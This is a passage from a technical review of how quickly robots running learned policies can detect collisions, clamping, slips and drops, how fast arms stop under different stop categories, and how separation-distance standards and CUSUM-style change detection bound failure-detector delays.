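| Observer, gain 200 per second | 43 N | 6 ms | Missed | Missed |
| Observer, gain 500 per second | 108 N | 6 ms | Missed | Missed |
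| With motion sensor | 29 N | 3 ms | 17 ms | 39 ms |

Raising the observer's gain from 20 to 100 per second halved the detection delay for the sharpest collision. Raising it further did not speed up detection, and at 200 per second the observer missed the gentler contacts. Clamping took about 40 ms to detect with every method that detected it, presumably because the force built up slowly. The motion sensor and its electronics cost less than €100, but an ordinary arm, with its joints in a chain, usually needs one on each link.

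These times end at the alarm, and the robot still has to stop. They also come from a light robot that carried no load and had a carefully measured model. Detection is harder during manipulation. If an arm picks up a 1 kg object that its model doesn't include, the extra weight looks like an outside force of about 10 N, which is nearly the lowest threshold in the table. A policy that pushes a plug into a socket also produces contact forces on purpose. To allow for deliberate contact, Haddadin and colleagues made the robot's reaction depend on the size of the force. A light push slowed the arm along its path or moved it back, and only a force above a second threshold triggered a collision reaction. The same approach should work for learned policies, although a task that needs firm pushing would require a higher second threshold, which would delay the alarm.

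The DLR team also tested a detector that compares the measured joint torques with those the planned motion should require. This detector is less noisy than the observer, but it assumes that the arm closely follows a smooth plan. The team prefers the observer when a vision system supplies targets during the motion, as a learned policy does.

### Slips

A slipping object makes the fingertips vibrate and shifts the pressure pattern under them. Two systems from 2026, *Reactive Slip Control* and *SlipSense*, use these signals. The first section covered their short detection delays, but their experiments also show what happens after detection.

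In *Reactive Slip Control in Multifingered Grasping*, the fingers contain a thin film that registers vibration 10,000 times a second and a grid that locates the contact. In bench tests, a motorised slide pulled on the grasped object while a position sensor recorded when it moved. Detection took 20.4 ± 6 ms in 20 of these trials. The detector was run on recordings afterwards, so it did not trigger the grip, which tightened on a preset schedule. After the grip began to tighten, the object slid 2.8 ± 1.5 mm and took 185 ± 27 ms to stop. Most of the delay was therefore mechanical, although the schedule raised the force gradually and a faster increase would presumably have stopped the object sooner.

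On the real gripper, where the data arrived in blocks and the delay was 100 to 400 ms, a lag that was harmless under a light pull could let the object slide much farther under a stronger one. When the pull rose from 2 to 6 N, the grip responded after 220 ms and the object slid only 3 mm. With a 10 N pull on a three-finger grasp, the grip responded sooner, after 130 ms, but the object slid 19 mm, nearly the length of a fingertip.

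The same paper puts the full human grip reflex at about 70 ms and the time for a touch signal to reach the motor system at about 50 ms. The bench result would be faster than both if the detector ran inside the controller, but the deployed version was slower than the human reflex.

*SlipSense* combines a pressure grid in the fingertip with an accelerometer. Its designers collected 1.4 million labelled frames from 37 objects, using a test stand that pulled each object through the grip at 2 to 18 mm/s. They counted slip as starting once the object had moved 0.07 mm. The system detected 76% of slips within 23 ms, including computing time. On unfamiliar objects, the typical delay was about 150 ms with the pressure grid alone, 12 ms with the accelerometer alone and 6 ms with both.

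The designers then connected the detector to a robot hand. In 100 trials, four people tried to pull 10 unfamiliar objects out of the hand in different directions and at different speeds. The hand detected every slip and kept hold of the object in 95 trials. Grip force peaked about 50 ms after detection. In the other five trials, the hand was holding a cable near the edge of a sensor, and squeezing pushed the cable out.

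This is strong evidence that a robot can stop a slip after it begins, but the designers did not measure the detection delay in the hand-pulled trials. They also have yet to validate the detector while the robot itself is moving, when motors and gears add vibration. *FORTE* (Shang, Seo and colleagues, 2025) points out that a hand pull usually starts from a firm grip, whereas objects normally slip because the grip is too weak.

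Shang and colleagues tested slip detection by lifting objects with a very light initial grip. Their soft fingers contain air channels whose pressure changes as the finger bends. The fingers detected slips within 100 ms, with 93% accuracy. The gripper succeeded in 91.9% of 310 grasps, many of them of slippery or fragile objects. Detection was slower than a human reflex but evidently fast enough for many everyday grasps.

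A false slip alarm matters less than a false alarm that stops the robot, because an unnecessary squeeze rarely interrupts the task. A slip detector can therefore be sensitive, unless the object is easily crushed, like a raspberry. *SlipSense* wrongly reported slip in up to 1.6% of frames on the unfamiliar objects when the same type of gripper held them by the fingertips. At 240 frames a second, that would be almost four false frames every second if they were evenly spread, but they are probably clustered. The robot hand had no false alarms in its 100 trials.

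### Drops

The time before a slip becomes a drop depends on how much friction remains. If the grip still carries a share *s* of the object's weight, the object accelerates downwards at *a* = *g*(1 − *s*), where *g* is 9.81 m/s². It leaves a contact patch of length *L* after

*t* = √(2*L*/*a*)

For a 2 cm patch and no friction, this gives √(0.04/9.81) = 0.064 s, or 64 ms. The table extends the calculation to grips that still carry some of the weight. A delay of 30 ms is roughly the combined detector and controller delay expected in *Reactive Slip Control*, 70 ms is close to the human reflex, and 250 ms is in the middle of the delays in that paper's real deployment.

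| Share of weight the grip still carries | Time to leave a 2 cm patch | Slipped after 30 ms | Slipped after 70 ms | Slipped after 250 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 ms | 4.4 mm | Lost | Lost |
| 50% | 90 ms | 2.2 mm | 12 mm | Lost |
| 90% | 200 ms | 0.4 mm | 2.4 mm | Lost |
| 99% | 640 ms | 0.04 mm | 0.2 mm | 3 mm |

A gripper with a 250 ms delay can save an object only if it was barely slipping. With a 70 ms delay, it can save most objects, but not one that falls freely.

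The robot has to notice a slip while the fingers still have enough room to stop the object. An object that has fallen freely by a distance *h* needs a friction force of *L*/(*L* − *h*) times its weight to stop within the patch. That is 1.3 times its weight after 30 ms, 2.6 times after 50 ms, and over 8 times by 60 ms, which would take a very hard squeeze. In practice, it is too late to tighten the grip from perhaps 10 or 15 ms before the object leaves the fingers, and earlier if the fingers need time to build up force.

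The latency tests in *SlipSense* only go up to 18 mm/s, a speed that a freely falling object exceeds within 2 ms. Detection was generally quicker in faster slips, so the sensor would probably be fast enough to detect the fall, but the hand needs 50 ms to reach peak force, which would take up most of the available time.

Once released, an object falls from a 0.9 m worktop to the floor in √(1.8/9.81) = 0.43 s and lands at 4.2 m/s. The fall takes much longer than the slip from the fingers, but a firmer grip no longer helps, and catching the object would require a second hand in the right place.

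### Which contacts leave time to respond

The table lists the time available in each event and the sensors that could detect the event within that time. The last column is a judgement that assumes a light arm and a fallback that takes effect without waiting for the policy.

| Event | Time available | Sensor fast enough to help | Can a response after contact prevent harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid blow to a head | 2 to 5 ms to peak force | None, as the motors are too weak | No |
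| Blow to an outstretched arm | Under 25 ms for the first peak | Joint torque or sensor skin | Only harm from the push after the peak |
| Blow to a chest at moderate speed | Tens of milliseconds | Joint torque or sensor skin | Largely |
| Hand clamped at 250 mm/s | About 7 ms to 140 N | Probably none | No, but backing off limits the injury |
| Hand clamped at 50 mm/s or less | 37 ms or more to 140 N | Joint torque with a low threshold, or sensor skin | Often, if the arm brakes quickly |
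| Object slipping with almost no friction | About 50 ms to tighten the grip | Fingertip vibration | Only with a very fast gripper |
| Object slipping slowly | 0.2 s to several seconds | Fingertip sensors, or a camera for the slowest slips | Usually |
| Object already falling from a worktop | 0.43 s | None that helps the gripper | No |

In the clamping cases, the detection threshold must be well below the force that does harm. With a threshold of 29 N, a hand stiffness of 75 N/mm and a limit of 140 N, the arm moves only 1.5 mm as the force rises from the threshold to the limit. The arm must stop within that distance, which includes its movement during both the remaining detection delay and braking.

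Of these events, a detector that uses camera images or the policy's activations can respond in time only to the slowest slips. It may still shorten a clamping event that has already done some damage. To prevent the other accidents, it has to raise an alarm before contact or sliding begins.

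## Stopping time and stopping distance

An arm keeps moving after an alarm. A small industrial arm swinging a 5 kg load at full speed and full reach needs about 0.4 s for a controlled stop, during which its wrist travels more than a metre. Learned policies usually move arms more slowly, which shortens the stop, but the alarm must still come early enough for the arm to stop before it causes harm.

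### From the alarm to standstill

The detector often runs on a separate computer, so its alarm first has to reach the arm's controller. That computer can replace the policy's targets with ones that bring the arm to rest, or it can switch an electrical safety input that triggers the manufacturer's stop. The controller responds at one of its next updates. Universal Robots' *UR10e User Manual* (2021) gives that arm's update rate as 500 per second, so this step can take as little as 2 ms. Then the motors slow the joints, or the brakes clamp them.

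For a joint that turns at speed *ω*, with moment of inertia *I* and a constant braking torque *τ*,

stopping time = *Iω*/*τ*

stopping angle = *Iω*²/2*τ*

Doubling the speed doubles the stopping time and quadruples the angle the joint turns while stopping. A load of mass *m* at a distance *r* from the joint adds *mr*² to the inertia, so a 5 kg load adds about 4 kg·m² at 0.9 m but only 1 kg·m² at 0.45 m. A stretched arm is therefore harder to stop than a folded one, and its hand also moves faster at the same joint speed. Gravity helps stop the arm when it rises and works against the brakes when it descends.

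Manufacturers account for these effects in their published stopping data. Universal Robots provides separate charts for the UR10e's base and shoulder joints at 33%, 66% and 100% of the maximum load, but one chart for the elbow at all loads. Franka Robotics' *Hardware Manual Franka Research 3* (2026) gives data for three levels of arm extension.

Measured stopping times and distances have two limits for a robot that runs a learned policy. Many come from tests in which only one joint moves, but a policy usually moves several at once. Doosan Robotics' *Measurement Methods and Conditions* warns that overlapping joint movements can lengthen the stopping distance. The measurements also describe a particular arm in good condition. *Robot stopping distances according to ISO 10218-1*, part of ABB's documentation for a small industrial arm, notes that the distance after a power cut can vary with the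 individual brakes and joint friction.

The same document mentions a short delay before a stop takes effect. If the arm is accelerating when the alarm comes, it will be moving faster by the time it starts to brake. This delay is part of reaction time in the timing condition, but Doosan Robotics counts its stop time from the stop signal, so its figures already include the delay. An engineer who uses those figures only has to add the time the alarm takes to produce a stop signal.

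### Stop categories and held objects

IEC 60204-1, the general standard for machines' electrical equipment, defines three stop categories. They differ in when the motors lose power, which can determine whether the robot keeps holding an object.

| Category | What the robot does | What can happen to a held object |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts motor power at once and stops with its brakes | Abrupt braking may shake it loose, and the gripper may lose power immediately |
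| 1 | Slows down under motor control, then cuts power | It stays in a powered grip during braking, but the gripper may lose power afterwards |
| 2 | Slows down under motor control and keeps the power on | The gripper can keep holding it |

The UR10e uses all three stop categories. Its emergency stop is a category 1 stop that also cuts power to the tool connector, which can supply a gripper. A signal from an external protective device triggers a category 2 stop and leaves the tool connector on. The arm makes a category 0 stop if it exceeds a safety limit or its safety system has a fault. After the same alarm, a gripper could therefore keep holding a glass or drop it, depending on which input receives the alarm.

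Some grippers can hold an object without power, for instance because a spring keeps them closed. Others don't, and Franka Robotics warns that objects may fall from the gripper when the power supply cuts out.

Category 2 seems the best choice for most detector alarms. Universal Robots tells users not to use the emergency stop for routine safeguarding. Franka Robotics says that an emergency stop at a bad moment can damage the workpiece, and that the arm may lose its calibration. A detector that triggered the emergency stop in 5% of successful runs could soon cause more damage than it prevented.

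An arm may also shift slightly after it has stopped. When an operator tests the emergency stop on the Franka Research 3, the arm drops a little and clicks into its mechanical locking bolts. ABB's *Product specification* (2020) for the IRB 14050, a light single-arm robot, warns that gravity and inertia can cause small movements in three joints after a category 0 stop. These movements matter little in open space, but they could tilt a full cup or press on a finger just below the gripper.

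A controlled stop is gentler but often takes longer. According to ABB's *Product specification* (2023) for the CRB 1300, the robot stays closer to its programmed path in a category 1 stop than in a category 0 stop. ABB also cautions that a category 0 stop does not necessarily have the longest stopping distance.

Even with the power on, braking can dislodge an object. A box resting on a flat plate with a friction coefficient of 0.3 starts to slide if the plate decelerates at more than 0.3 × 9.81 = 2.9 m/s². From 1 m/s, a stop that keeps the box in place takes at least 0.34 s and 17 cm. If a person's hand is in the way, the robot should brake harder, even though the box may fall. The stopping time in the timing condition therefore depends on what the stop is meant to protect.

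### Published stopping times

ABB publishes stopping times for one joint moving at maximum speed, with the arm fully stretched and carrying its maximum load. The table gives figures for the base joint of three arms, taken from the specification of the IRB 14050 and from ABB's *Product specification* (2021) for each of the IRB 1200 and the IRB 760, a large palletising robot. The last column is the stopping angle multiplied by the arm's reach, an estimate of how far the arm's outer end travels while stopping.

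| Arm | Maximum load | Stop category | Stopping time | Stopping angle | Distance at full reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRB 14050 | 0.5 kg | 0 | 0.37 s | 23° | 0.22 m |
| IRB 1200-5/0.9 | 5 kg | 0 | 0.24 s | 36° | 0.57 m |
| IRB 1200-5/0.9 | 5 kg | 1 | 0.41 s | 75° | 1.18 m |
| IRB 760-450/3.2 | 450 kg | 0 | 0.75 s | 32.9° | 1.84 m |
| IRB 760-450/3.2 | 450 kg | 1 | 1.19 s | 54.3° | 3.03 m |

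A short stopping time doesn't guarantee a short stopping distance. The IRB 14050 takes longer to stop than the IRB 1200 does in category 0, but it travels less than half as far. The third joint of the IRB 1200 takes almost the same time to stop in category 0 (0.34 s) as in category 1 (0.36 s), but it turns 22° in the first and 34° in the second. The joint presumably loses more of its speed early in a category 0 stop, when the brakes clamp.

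The fast stop can make the gripper drop what it is holding. If the base joint of the IRB 1200 slows evenly over 36° in 0.24 s, the outer end of the arm decelerates at about 20 m/s², twice the acceleration of gravity. The fingers would have to support about 2.2 times the object's weight to hold it against both braking and gravity. A grip only just firm enough for lifting would fail.

These figures are for full speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (Zhang, Faris and colleagues, 2026) uses a datasheet stopping time of 0.15 s at medium speed for the UR5, a smaller arm from Universal Robots. If the arm starts at 0.3 m/s and slows evenly, it travels about 2 cm before stopping. At such speeds, a slow detector can easily take longer to detect a failure than the arm takes to stop.

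### From contact to standstill on a UR10e

The figures above are measured from a stop signal. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* also reports a measurement from the detection of a collision. The team covered a UR10e in touch-sensitive skin and ran it into a hanging bucket at 600 mm/s. The median time from detected contact to standstill was 0.22 s, and the arm travelled a median of 1.5 cm after detection.

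The median stopping distance of 1.5 cm looks short for a median stopping time of 0.22 s. An arm moving at 600 mm/s covers 1.5 cm in 25 ms, and it would travel 6.6 cm if it slowed evenly over 0.22 s. Either the arm lost most of its speed almost at once and then took a while to settle, or the part that hit the bucket was moving more slowly than the end of the arm, where the team set the speed.

The measurement also leaves out the time before detection. The skin sends about 30 readings per second and the whole control loop runs at about 25 cycles per second, so up to 40 ms can pass before the software registers a touch.

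Moving 1.5 cm after contact is modest if the robot hits something that can swing away, but it could crush a hand against a table. The team tested clamping separately by driving the arm at 400 mm/s into a force gauge fixed to a table. The force averaged 98 ± 44 N over 60 impacts. A foam pad on the gauge cushioned the impacts, and the team estimated that the force would have been 117 ± 53 N without it. That average is below the 140 N limit for sustained contact, but if the forces were roughly normally distributed, about a third of impacts without the pad would exceed the limit.

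The team needed the foam because their stop command was delayed. The UR10e has an internal safety controller that stops the arm when motor current gets too high or the arm strays from its path. Without the foam, this controller sometimes stopped the arm before the team's command took effect. A detector on an external computer could have the same delay, which is a good reason to connect its alarm to the arm's safety input.

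The team considered 0.22 s acceptable because it is below the half-second limit for transient contact, but a trapped hand can be hurt much sooner.

### Safety distances in the standards

Machine-safety standards convert response times into distances. A light curtain in front of a press, for example, has to be far enough away that the press stops before a hand can reach it. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula from the 2024 edition of ISO 13855:

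*S* = (*K* × *T*) + *D*_DS + *Z*

- *S* is the minimum distance between the safeguard and the danger point. It must be at least 100 mm.
- *K* is the speed at which a person approaches: 2,000 mm/s for a reaching arm and 1,600 mm/s for walking.
- *T* is the total response time. It adds the response time of the safety system, the time the machine takes to stop and a tolerance.
- *D*_DS allows for how far someone can reach past the protective device.
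- *Z* is an extra margin for the particular application, such as measurement error or brakes that weaken with use.

If the distance calculated with *K* = 2,000 mm/s exceeds 500 mm, the engineer may recalculate it with *K* = 1,600 mm/s, but the safeguard must still be at least 500 mm away. For *T* = 0.3 s and no extra margins, the first calculation gives 600 mm and the second 480 mm, so the 500 mm minimum applies.

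An arm can also move towards the person while it stops, so the 2024 edition adds a term *S*_M for a moving hazard. For a robot that keeps a constant speed *v*₀ until it brakes with deceleration *d* for a time *t*_m, the term is

*S*_M = *v*₀*T* − (*d*/2)*t*_m²

Suppose a robot moving at 1 m/s takes 0.1 s to respond and then brakes at 5 m/s² for 0.2 s until it stops. It travels 0.1 m before braking and 0.1 m while braking, so its stopping distance is 0.2 m.

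The 2016 specification ISO/TS 15066 has a similar formula for speed and separation monitoring. In this mode, sensors track how far away people are, and the robot slows down or stops before they get too close. The minimum gap is the protective separation distance:

*S*_p = *S*_h + *S*_r + *S*_s + *C* + *Z*_d + *Z*_r

Here *S*_h is how far the person moves before the robot stands still. The robot moves a distance *S*_r before it starts to brake and *S*_s while braking. *C* is how far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it. *Z*_d and *Z*_r cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

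The two formulas have nearly the same structure. *K* × *T* corresponds to *S*_h, *S*_M to *S*_r + *S*_s, *D*_DS to *C*, and *Z* to the two position errors. Both use a distance to express the timing condition that the robot must stop before the person reaches it.

The separation distance has become more binding since 2016. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the second part of the robot safety standard ISO 10218, incorporates most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066. It puts the separation distance in a normative annex, so anyone who claims to meet the standard in this mode has to follow it. It gives the force limits for contact as guidance, in an informative annex.

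The 2025 standard still cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 and states that only the cited edition applies, so an engineer who follows it isn't automatically bound by the 2024 formula. The 2025 standard covers only industrial workplaces closed to the public, which excludes household robots that run learned policies.

### A worked example, with a slower detector

Zhang and colleagues calculated a protective separation distance for a UR5 that places blocks on a table next to a person. They assumed that a hand moves towards the robot at 0.8 m/s and the robot towards the hand at 0.3 m/s. The controller reacts in 0.08 s and the arm stops in another 0.15 s.

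The last column shows the result if the stop has to wait for a learned detector that takes 0.5 s longer and the other values stay the same.

| Term | Calculation | Original | Detector 0.5 s slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's movement, *S*_h | 0.8 × (0.08 + 0.15) | 0.184 m | 0.584 m |
| Robot's movement before braking, *S*_r | 0.3 × 0.08 | 0.024 m | 0.174 m |
| Robot's movement while braking, *S*_s | ½ × 0.3 × 0.15 | 0.023 m | 0.023 m |
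| Intrusion distance, *C* | Assumed | 0.080 m | 0.080 m |
| Position errors, *Z*_d + *Z*_r | 0.02 + 0.02 | 0.040 m | 0.040 m |
| Total | | about 0.35 m | about 0.90 m |

The slower detector adds (0.8 + 0.3) × 0.5 = 0.55 m. If the person walked at 1.6 m/s, the original distance would be about 0.53 m and the slower detector would add 0.95 m.

This extension is only an illustration, because the standards' formulas concern people approaching a machine, while a learned detector may respond to a strange image or an inconsistent action unrelated to a person's position. *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13855:2024) does not cover people who are running, jumping or falling. It also excludes risks from ejected materials and gravity falls, so its formula can't be used to decide when a robot must react to a slipping glass.

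A learned detector also has no response time that an engineer could safely enter as *T*. Pilz says that an engineer who measures *T* must use the highest of ten measurements. A detector's median delay would therefore be the wrong figure, and a detector that misses one failure in ten has no upper limit on its delay.

The same arithmetic is still useful when the robot is heading for an object. If a UR5 moves towards a vase at 0.3 m/s, it travels 4.7 cm with the original reaction and stopping times, and almost 20 cm if the alarm comes 0.5 s later. The robot covers nearly all of the extra distance at full speed, so better brakes would hardly help.

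The original 0.35 m may be slightly low even for its intended purpose. The 0.08 s is the controller's reaction time, but the camera system in the experiment tracks the hand 10 times per second, so a hand position can be another 0.1 s out of date. That adds 11 cm at these speeds unless the margins already cover it.

People in the experiment also came closer than the calculated distance. The robot used simulated springs to move away from approaching hands, and five people tested each setting for over a minute. With weak, short-range springs, the hand was within 0.35 m of the robot for an average of 4.6 s per trial. Stronger springs with a longer range reduced this to 0.5 s. The person and the robot fill the same 24 cm grid, so requiring them to stay 0.90 m apart would make sharing the task nearly impossible.

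### What stop zones cost in production

Many robot cells enforce the separation distance with a fixed stop zone on the floor, and a laser scanner stops the robot when someone enters it. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, use this condition for the radius of the zone:

*R* ≥ *vt*_r + *v*_h(*t*_r + *v*/*a*) + *v*²/2*a* + *C*

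Here *v* is the robot's speed, *v*_h the person's walking speed, *t*_r the reaction time and *a* the robot's deceleration. With *v* = 1 m/s, *v*_h = 1.6 m/s, *t*_r = 0.2 s and *a* = 5 m/s², the radius is 0.94 m plus *C*. The person's movement accounts for about two thirds of the 0.94 m. Halving the robot's speed reduces the 0.94 m only to about 0.61 m, because the person still walks 0.32 m during the reaction time.

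A large zone lets the robot work fast, but the robot keeps stopping for people who are only passing by. Each time, it has to brake, restart and accelerate back to full speed. A small zone causes fewer stops, but the robot must move more slowly or brake harder, and a heavy load may rule out harder braking.

Bajrami and colleagues looked for the best compromise by recording where people walked over several production shifts. They replayed those paths against different zone sizes and counted the stops each would have caused. In one cell, they proposed shrinking the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, and a safety engineer had to approve any change. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells they tested. Two cells are a small sample, but the team found no other companies willing to take part. The participating companies were reluctant to change a safety setup that had already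 passed inspection, because every change requires a new risk assessment.

A dynamic zone can be smaller than a fixed one because its size changes with the robot's current motion. Bajrami and colleagues cite a controller that continually recalculates the zone and the fastest possible stop. It cut total task time by up to 26.5% compared with a similar dynamic method, and by up to 60.8% compared with fixed zones based on ISO/TS 15066. The savings may not carry over to a factory, because the tests used ideal information about where people were.

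A slow detector would undo much of this gain. For a robot moving at 1 m/s and a person walking at 1.6 m/s, another 0.5 s of reaction time adds 1.3 m to the zone's radius. That would nearly double a radius of 1.435 m, so the robot would stop for many more passers-by.

Robots that allow contact have a similar trade-off. In tests with the skin-covered UR10e at 600 mm/s, the task took 14.5 s on average when the robot stopped at every touch, and 8 s when it stopped only if it estimated that the force would exceed a limit. The bucket sometimes swung back and hit the arm again, which caused extra stops, so the saving would probably be smaller in ordinary work.

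*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a factory where learned controllers insert and solder motor cables. A laser sensor and a neural network monitor two zones around the unfenced robot. The robot stops if anything enters the inner zone and slows to 70% of its normal speed if something is only in the outer zone, which extends 0.3 to 0.6 m beyond the table. The team describes the monitor as a research prototype without safety certification.

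The robot needed 159 s per motor without interruptions. It made 108 motors in about 5 hours and 10 minutes, or one every 172 s. Pauses, slowdowns and material handling therefore added roughly 8% to the time per motor, a modest increase for a robot that workers approached only every 12 to 15 minutes. The outer zone gives little warning because a person moving at 1.6 m/s crosses it in 0.2 to 0.4 s. A monitor half a second slower would respond only after the person had entered the stop zone.

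## Delay from gathering evidence

Suppose a camera supplies 10 frames per second and a detector scores each one instantly. If noise pushes the score above the alarm threshold in one frame out of 1,000 during normal work, the detector will interrupt a healthy robot every 100 seconds on average. Raising the threshold prevents this, but then the score may also stay below it for a long time during a real failure.

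The usual solution adds up the scores across frames, so that many slightly odd frames count as much as one very odd frame. This detects faint signs of trouble far sooner than a high threshold on single frames would, but it still takes several frames, however fast the computer is. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection, where a stream of measurements changes at an unknown moment and the aim is to detect the change as soon as possible without too many false alarms.

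### The CUSUM rule

The study of change detection began in factory quality control. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) recount in *Quickest Change Detection* that Walter Shewhart's control charts raised an alarm when a single measurement fell outside its limits. E. S. Page later proposed the cumulative sum (CUSUM), which also uses earlier measurements.

CUSUM needs two probability distributions for the score *x*: *f*₀ in normal operation and *f*₁ after a failure has begun. Each frame contributes

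*ℓ* = ln( *f*₁(*x*) / *f*₀(*x*) )

which is positive if the score is more typical of failure and negative if it is more typical of normal work. The rule keeps a running total *W*, starting from zero, and alarms when *W* reaches a threshold *b*:

*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + *ℓ*ₙ)

In normal operation *ℓ* is negative on average, so *W* keeps falling back to zero. After the failure begins, *ℓ* is positive on average and *W* climbs. Without the floor at zero, a long period of normal operation would build up a large negative total that evidence of failure would first have to cancel.

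For example, suppose the score normally averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a failure raises the average to 1. Then *ℓ* = *x* − 0.5. A score of 2 adds 1.5 to the total, and a score of 0 subtracts 0.5. With *b* = 9.2, six scores of 2 in a row would fall just short of an alarm.

The average of *ℓ* after the failure begins is the Kullback-Leibler divergence *D* between the two distributions. *D* measures the average evidence per frame in nats, where one nat multiplies the odds of a failure by about 2.7. In the example, *D* is 0.5 nats per frame.

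### Lorden's limit on the delay

Gary Lorden, a mathematician at Caltech, worked out how fast any such rule can be. According to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, much of his early work on the problem grew out of collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, judged a rule by its worst-case delay, meaning the average delay when the change comes at the least favourable moment and after the least favourable earlier measurements. If the mean time between false alarms is *γ* frames, and *γ* is large, the smallest possible worst-case delay is about

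delay = ln *γ* / *D*

CUSUM reaches this limit as false alarms become rare, and George Moustakides later proved that no rule does better by Lorden's criterion at any false-alarm rate. The limit contains a logarithm because the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold *b*, while the delay grows linearly, as *b*/*D* (*Sequential change-point detection*, 2022).

If each frame provides 0.5 nats of evidence and one false alarm is allowed per 10,000 frames, the delay is ln(10,000)/0.5, or about 18 frames. At 10 frames per second, that is a delay of 1.8 s and a false alarm roughly every 17 minutes. Making false alarms 100 times rarer, or one every 28 hours, adds only 0.9 s to the delay. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated a closely related rule for the same change in the score. When they cut the probability of a premature alarm by a factor of 100, the average delay rose from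 18.6 to 27.6 measurements, close to the predicted increase of 9.2.

Signal strength affects the delay much more. The table assumes normally distributed scores, 10 frames per second and one false alarm per 10,000 frames. The last column is for a detector that evaluates each frame separately.

| Rise in average score | Evidence per frame | Delay by Lorden's formula | Average delay with single frames |
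|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 0.125 nats | 7.4 s | 156 s |
| 1 standard deviation | 0.5 nats | 1.8 s | 31 s |
| 2 standard deviations | 2 nats | 0.5 s | 2.3 s |
| 3 standard deviations | 4.5 nats | 0.2 s | 0.4 s |
| 4 standard deviations | 8 nats | 0.1 s | 0.2 s |

Accumulating evidence is essential for detecting faint signals but makes little difference for strong ones, which helps explain why touch sensors can be so fast. If a fingertip sensor takes 240 readings per second and its score jumps by three standard deviations when an object slips, three readings (about 12 ms) are enough to detect the slip, even with only one false alarm every 17 minutes.

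The formula is approximate, especially when the delay is only a few frames. For a rise of one standard deviation, a more precise approximation gives an average of about 15 frames instead of 18. The formula also gives only the average delay, so some failures take longer to detect. By a rough calculation, one alarm in ten would come 2.5 s or more after the change. An engineer who has to guarantee a stop should plan for those cases.

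### Why a faster camera helps less than it seems

At 100 frames per second, the same 17 minutes between false alarms corresponds to 100,000 frames. The formula then gives a delay of 11.5/0.5 = 23 frames, or 0.23 s, which is much less than 1.8 s. But the formula assumes that every frame provides independent evidence. The arm and the lighting hardly change over 10 ms, so a reflection that raises one score will probably raise the next few as well.

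Veeravalli and Banerjee describe how T. L. Lai extended the limit to measurements that depend on each other. The limit then depends on how much new evidence each frame adds, given all the earlier ones. In a simple model where neighbouring scores have a correlation of *ρ* and the correlation fades steadily with time, a lasting rise in the average score supplies (1 − *ρ*)/(1 + *ρ*) times as much evidence per frame as it would if the frames were independent.

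If *ρ* is 0.8 at 100 frames per second, each frame supplies 0.056 nats instead of 0.5, and the delay is 2.1 s. With the same noise, the delay would be 2.3 s at 10 frames per second, so a tenfold increase in frame rate shortens it by only about 0.2 s. Adding a different kind of sensor would probably help more, because its errors are less likely to coincide with the camera's.

When scores arrive slowly, detection can take several seconds even if the scores are independent. A detector that reads the policy's activations every 400 ms gets only 2,500 scores in 17 minutes. If each score adds 0.5 nats of evidence, the detector needs about 16 scores, or 6.3 s, to detect a failure.

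### Which false-alarm rate the theory uses

Lorden's limit uses the rate of false alarms over time, whereas robotics papers usually report the share of successful runs with a false alarm. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to errors in language-model output, makes the same distinction between rates per token and per document. One rate is easy to convert to the other if runs are similar in length. A 5% false-alarm rate in runs of 200 frames is about one false alarm per 4,000 frames, which implies a delay of about 17 frames at 0.5 nats per frame. Lowering the rate to 1% adds about three frames.

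A more serious obstacle is that CUSUM requires *f*₁, the distribution of scores after a failure begins. Many robot detectors learn only from successful runs because failures are too varied or too dangerous to collect, so their designers cannot calculate *ℓ*. These detectors instead threshold or sum an anomaly score. Lorden's limit still applies to them, but they are not guaranteed to come close to it.

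### FAIL-Detect: one score at a time

FAIL-Detect comes closest to Shewhart's approach. Its most consistent score, logpZO, uses a network that learns to turn observations from successful runs into random noise that follows a standard bell curve. An unfamiliar observation tends to produce a value far from the curve's centre, which gives a high score. The score uses only the latest two observations, and one high score triggers an alarm.

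The threshold varies over the run. Xu and colleagues set it by averaging the scores of successful runs at each step, then adding a margin wide enough that a chosen share of other successful runs never crosses the threshold. A grasp can therefore have a higher threshold than a simple reach. But the margin has to allow for the largest deviation in a whole run, so a small, persistent change may never trigger an alarm.

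Xu and colleagues tested several scores on four simulated tasks, and on real robots that folded towels and cleaned up a spill. The best score in each setting had a balanced accuracy (the average of the true-positive rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm) of about 75% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. In their examples, the score jumped when a square nut slipped out of the gripper and when two arms dropped a hammer. A single score is enough to detect such large, sudden changes, but by then the robot has already lost the object. The team acknowledges that its scores ignore longer patterns over time, and suggests that including them could improve failure prediction.

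### STAC: a sum over the whole run

STAC, the part of Sentinel that checks whether successive action chunks agree, samples many chunks at each policy call and measures the distance between one call's samples and the next call's. Comparing only one chunk from each call would be misleading, since a policy might reasonably pass an obstacle on the left in one sample and on the right in another.

STAC adds up these distances from the start of the run. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) explain that the sum can reveal a policy that jitters slightly throughout a run, and one that is inconsistent more often than usual. They set a conformal threshold from the final sums of successful runs. The final sum is the highest in each run because distances are never negative.

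On a real robot that pushed a chair, STAC detected 8 of 10 failures, on average 9.8 s into the run, and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs. The vision-language model in Sentinel detected 9 of the failures, at 12.9 s on average. Together they detected all 10, still with one false alarm. Agia and colleagues reserve the slower model for failures that they consider less urgent, such as a robot that steadily does the wrong thing. STAC caught only 44% of these failures in simulation.

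### When a sum mostly measures the length of the run

STAC's sum rises with every policy call, even when nothing is wrong, whereas in CUSUM normal frames lower the total or leave it at zero.

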